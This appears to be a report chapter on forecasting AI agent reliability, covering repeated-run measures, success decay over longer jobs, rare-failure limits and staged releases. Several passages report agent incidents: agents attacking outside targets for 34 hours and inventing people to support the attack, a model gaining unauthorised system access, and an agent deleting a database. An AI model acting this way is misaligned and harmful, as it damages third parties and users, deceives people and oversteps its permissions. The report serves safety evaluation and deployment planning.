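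Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber safeguards attacked real targets in the AISI incident. AISI, however, had not expected behaviour of that extent and severity, and had been unsure whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people. Willison's argument explains why an attack was likely, but not why the agent continued the attack for 34 hours and invented people to support it.

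In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found the transcript only in August, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An evaluator who relied on published results in July could not have known about this relevant precedent.

The Replit deletion was the least surprising of the three, because any program with permission to delete a database might do so. But coding benchmarks did not measure how often an agent would do this, so users could learn only that the agent wrote code well.

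### How much incidents reveal about typical reliability

One objection to this evidence is that people notice incidents because they are bad. People rarely publish investigations of migrations that went smoothly, and we can infer little about how an agent usually performs from three disasters among many millions of runs.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how strong this objection is. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about, which makes the rate one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agent probably had no opportunity to attack an outsider. An earlier scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In AISI's tests with Mythos 5, the rate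 was about one in five. The tests also used different models and safeguards, so the conditions alone don't explain the whole range, but the choice of denominator matters a great deal.

Selection can also make agents look safer than they are. Anthropic's first scan missed the January case, and neither scan would detect a failure that left no trace in the transcripts. Benchmarks can miss failures too, because a grader that checks only the final answer can count a harmful run as solved.

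The objection is therefore right about averages. A company should not lower its estimate of how often an agent completes a migration because other agents attacked Hugging Face. But it should stop assuming that a serious failure is impossible because none appeared in testing, even though it would need many more runs to put an upper limit on the probability. It can also look for conditions that its own job shares with these cases. For example, the agent can't keep the shop open for the entire migration, so the company could tell it to stop and report when it can't meet a requirement, and then test whether it does.

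## Forecasting methods: estimating reliability beyond what was tested

Testing whether the agent stops when it can't meet a requirement gives the company a number for one situation. To decide whether the agent should run the migration, it needs a forecast for the whole job, including parts that no test covered. An evaluator can build one in six steps:

1. Name the system, the job, its length and the failure to forecast.
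2. Run the same tests several times, with small changes in conditions.
3. Measure how success changes with length.
4. Put an upper limit on failures too rare to appear in testing.
5. Correct the forecast with results from live use.
6. Report a range, and update it as the agent gets more responsibility.

These steps come from different lines of research, and the combination is largely untested.

### What exactly to forecast

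Nobody can check the claim that an agent is "90% reliable", because it leaves out the job and the conditions. A usable forecast would specify the model version, the company's own scaffold and a fixed budget, then give the chance that the agent moves every customer record within 48 hours, interrupts the shop for less than ten minutes, and causes no missing or duplicate orders that anyone discovers within 30 days. If the company halves the budget, it needs a new forecast.

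Ordinary and disastrous failures need separate forecasts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm but a few are catastrophic. Suppose the migration has a 10% chance of stopping halfway, which would cost $2,000 of an engineer's time, and a 0.5% chance of destroying order records worth $1 million. The expected losses are $200 and $5,000, so the rarer failure has 25 times the expected loss, a difference that a single success rate would not show. For agents that act on outside systems, the survey also recommends evaluating how well the company can recover from a failure and keep control of the agent.

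### Repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues turned their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures, which give an evaluator a good list of what to vary and record.

| Dimension | Measures | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Faults injected with a probability of 20%, altered tool interfaces, five paraphrases of each instruction |
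| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations | A language model reviewed the runs |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

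Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instruction. The computing resources an agent used also varied widely between runs, especially on harder tasks. A company should therefore test several wordings of its instruction and forecast the cost as a range.

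Recent models' confidence ratings are much better calibrated. An agent is well calibrated if, when it is 80% confident, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination, which means being more confident on the tasks the agent passes than on those it fails, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. Without discrimination, an engineer can't use the ratings to decide which results to check. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its failures the same rating as its successes.

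Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but some dependence remains. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs the agent passed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always passes or always fails. If a newer model sometimes solves tasks that its predecessor always failed, its accuracy rises and its consistency falls. This may account for part of the lag, but the effect must fade as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent with 99% average success must score at least 0.96. The measure is also noisy with only five runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run should score 0 but would average 0.2.

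The researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark, and neither benchmark includes tasks that last for days. The same agent could also be reliable on one benchmark and not on the other, according to the *Key Findings* page of the team's online dashboard. An evaluator should apply the researchers' measures to tasks that resemble the company's own rather than rely on the published scores.

### From ten stages to twenty

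Suppose the company's migration has 20 stages, but most of its rehearsals have 10. The agent passes each stage 95% of the time when it starts from a correct checkpoint, which predicts 60% success over ten stages (0.95¹⁰). In full ten-stage runs, it succeeds only 40% of the time. The horizon residual, the logarithm of predicted over observed success, is about 0.4. The forecast for 20 stages depends on how this residual changes as the job gets longer.

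| Assumption | Calculation | Forecast for 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
| The residual stays at 0.4 | 0.36 × 2/3 | 24% |
| The residual doubles with length | 0.36 × (2/3)² | 16% |

The 36% forecast is hard to defend because it leaves out a shortfall the company has already seen. The 24% forecast would fit a problem that occurs once per run, such as misreading the instruction at the start. The 16% forecast would fit a burden that grows with every stage, such as clutter in the files. It equals 0.40², so the half-life model gives the same forecast from the full runs alone.

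The company may already have data that can help it choose between the forecasts. If it can check each stage of its ten-stage runs, it can calculate the pass rate at each stage among the runs that reached it. A steady rate of about 91% supports the 16% forecast, while a low rate at the start followed by 95% supports the 24% forecast. The rate might instead fall from 95% at the first stage to about 88% at the tenth. If it kept falling in the same way, only about 7% of the 20-stage runs would succeed. The rates for the late stages are the least certain because fewer than half of the runs would reach the tenth stage.

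Complete runs of a different length are a more direct test. At five stages, the predicted success rate is 52% with a fixed residual and 63% with a growing one. About 140 runs would give the company an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the difference between 24% and 16% directly would take about 200 runs of 20 stages, or up to 4,000 stages of work instead of 700. But short runs can't reveal a problem that starts only at the fifteenth stage, for example when the scaffold first compresses the conversation and drops a rule, so the company still needs at least some full-length runs.

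Peng and colleagues advise against tests whose predicted success rate is close to zero or one, since such tests reveal little about the residual. They also warn that multiplying stage results works only if the job follows one fixed path. If the agent can retry a failed stage or take a different route, the evaluator has to simulate the job as a series of moves between states, each with its own probability.

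The uncertainty within each forecast is larger than the difference between them. If the 40% comes from 20 successes in 50 runs, the true rate is probably between 28% and 54%. Even if the stage rate of 95% is exact, that gives a forecast of 17% to 32% with a fixed residual and 8% to 29% with a growing one. A one-point error in the stage rate would move the simple forecast from 36% to 29% or 44%, and measuring the rate to within one point would take about 1,800 stage tests. Across both assumptions, the forecast is between 8% and 32%. Every figure in that range is too low for an unsupervised migration, so the company doesn't need to pay to find out which assumption is right.

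The range still depends on the rehearsals being similar to each other. If the agent always succeeds on 40% of the databases and always fails on the rest, success at 20 stages could stay near 40%. Running the agent repeatedly on each database would show whether this is the case.

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A set of tests with no disasters still allows for some in later use. The upper limit is the same 3/n that applied to METR's tasks, known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

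(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a company that used the agent 10,000 times would see about 100 failures. The 1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since the true rate could be zero and nobody can tell from these runs which it is. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

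In practice, test runs often provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 databases, and some rare feature of a database makes the agent delete data every time. The company has then tested only 30 databases, and up to about 10% of all databases could have that feature. Failures can also go undetected. In the step-by-step audit by Rahman and colleagues, a search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. If such a search is the only evidence that the 300 runs were clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4%.

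### Extrapolating from near failures

The rule of three treats a run that nearly went wrong the same as one that was never at risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that difference. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if the model answers it enough times. The chance that any one answer is harmful is the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the paper measures how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases.

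In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Testing ten times as many prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then produce a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found no harmful answers.

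The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Because the fit uses only ten prompts, a few unusual ones can shift the forecast a lot.

The test used large sets of generated prompts asking for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For four Claude models, the method used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the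 risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. This lower rate of underestimation may be the method's most useful property for a company worried about disasters.

These tests concerned single answers, and the researchers could often calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes far less computation than sampling thousands of replies. An agent's run can take hours and branch at every step, so nobody can calculate its chance of disaster that way. A company could instead save the state of its rehearsals just before the agent does something irreversible, and estimate the chance of a harmful command at each of those points. AISI's replays of a single incident in 2026 measured a probability of this kind, but they didn't extrapolate from it to rarer situations.

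Both the rule of three and this extrapolation assume that the test cases and the live cases come from the same source. If the rehearsal server has no backups, the agent can't delete any, however many times the company runs the test, so the upper limit on the failure rate will be low but won't apply to the live server. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a small trial with real users can reduce the mismatch, but such data can't cover later changes. The rule of three and the extrapolation also don't cover agents that influence one another, as in the Hugging Face case.

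Running the same test more times doesn't help with such differences. The company has to list what the live system has that the rehearsal lacks, then either add each item to the rehearsal or remove the agent's access to it.

### Correcting the forecast during a staged release

Live results should gradually replace the test results. One simple method is to take a weighted average in which the test forecast counts as a chosen number of live jobs. Suppose the test forecast is that an agent will handle 95% of refunds correctly, and the company counts this as 20 live refunds, 19 of them correct. If the agent gets 16 of its first 20 live refunds right, the new estimate is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. After 500 live refunds, the test forecast has little effect on the estimate.

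The weight is a judgment, and the gap between benchmarks and company records is a good reason to keep it small. The company should also check whether the live results are compatible with the forecast. If the true success rate were 95%, four or more failures in 20 would occur less than 2% of the time, so the company should look for a difference between its tests and its live system before continuing.

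A staged release limits the damage while these data come in. The agent might first only propose refunds, then issue small ones with approval, and later without it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sealed trial to live use, and higher levels for agents that work without review. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but not an acceptable unsupervised system.

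The migration happens only once, so the company has to divide the job itself into stages. The agent can rehearse on a copy, then move a few unimportant tables, then copy everything while the old database stays in service. Each stage gives the company new evidence before the switchover, when undoing a mistake becomes much harder.

An engineer's corrections can hide failures here too, so the company should record what the agent was about to do as well as what happened. The number of corrections doesn't directly measure the work they cause. METR points out that if an agent needs half as many interventions, its failures will probably be more complex, so each intervention will take more labour.

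### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts of benchmark progress can be checked. In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been released a month earlier and had a horizon of about an hour. At the seven-month rate, three doublings would have taken the horizon to about 8 hours by November 2026.

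Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level by February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The trend implied 3.3 hours for that month, below the lower end of METR's interval (5.3 hours). Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's chart as four months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 38 hours by November, nearly five times the forecast, though METR's tasks can't confirm a figure that high.

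Individual forecasters made the same mistake. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. By then, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably, so the evidence for rapid progress was mostly about capability rather than reliability.

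Some forecasts were too fast. In August 2025, the blog post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The post put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase the share of computing they devote to reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November results give little support to a slowdown in 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

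Small differences in the assumed growth rate matter more in longer-range forecasts. METR's original trend put a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. The horizon would reach one month in mid-2027 if it grew from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 131 days. Forecasts differ even more if growth speeds up. METR notes that changing a well-known forecasting model's assumption about how much easier each doubling gets can move its predicted date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

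The meaning of a horizon of several weeks is also unclear. Cotra argues that long human projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, so an agent that could dependably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. But errors still compound when a project is divided. A six-month project might consist of thirteen 80-hour tasks, and an agent that succeeds on each 80% of the time would complete all thirteen only about 5% of the time, unless someone catches and repairs the failures along the way.

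Models passed long, automatically graded tasks sooner than trend forecasts predicted. But forecasts of reliability at work were too high, because they wrongly assumed that models that passed those tasks would also succeed at real jobs of the same length. According to Naam, 80% horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw.

Forecasters can't rely on the errors to cancel out. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to the 50% horizon's, but OpenAI's figures imply that its internal 80% horizon barely changed between March and October while its 50% horizon more than doubled. A forecaster should therefore predict benchmark scores and the gap between scores and live results separately, and record how each prediction turns out.

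### Cost, unstable corrections and new models

An obvious objection to all this is the expense. METR's time-horizon measurement takes about 1,000 runs per model and covers only ordinary success. A small company can't rehearse a migration 30,000 times.

A company usually doesn't need thousands of test runs to use an agent safely. Twenty supervised jobs may be enough if a failure does little harm and is easy to notice. When a failure would be ruinous, changing the system is often easier than measuring its reliability. For example, a company that wants the chance of losing its database to be below one in 1,000 would need 3,000 clean runs to show this by testing. It could instead remove the agent's permission to delete the database and keep a backup on a server the agent can't reach. It would then have to test the backup, which is much easier than testing the agent.

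Another objection is that the correction from benchmark to workplace success rates changes too quickly to be useful. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. In March they were 23% and 13% in the two length bands, against 70% and 61% on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster could have measured these gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), extended METR's trend to October, and assumed the gaps would stay the same.

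| Estimated human time | October forecast from the benchmark trend | Same forecast with the March correction | OpenAI's October result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 84% | 39% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 77% | 24% | 35% |

The agents did better than the corrected forecasts predicted, by 7 and 11 percentage points, so the correction was unstable. But without it the forecasts would have been too high by 38 and 42 points, so even an outdated correction was much better than none. This evidence covers one company and one period, and OpenAI's models may not have followed METR's trend exactly. Because the correction is unstable, it makes sense to widen the forecast range and measure the gap again every few months.

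New models are a harder problem. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a company may finish testing one model just as its supplier releases the next. Old results can also become impossible to reproduce. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, it re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

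Much of the work carries over to a new model. The company keeps its tasks, its definitions of failure and its records of live jobs, so it can run the new model on the same rehearsals and compare the two directly. For ordinary success, it can start from the old correction and give it less weight. It should not reuse the old correction for rare failures. GPT-5.5 had a clean record in AISI's simulated scenarios, but its successors did not. The count of clean runs therefore starts again at zero, and until that count has grown, the company should give the new agent no more freedom than it gave the old one at the start.
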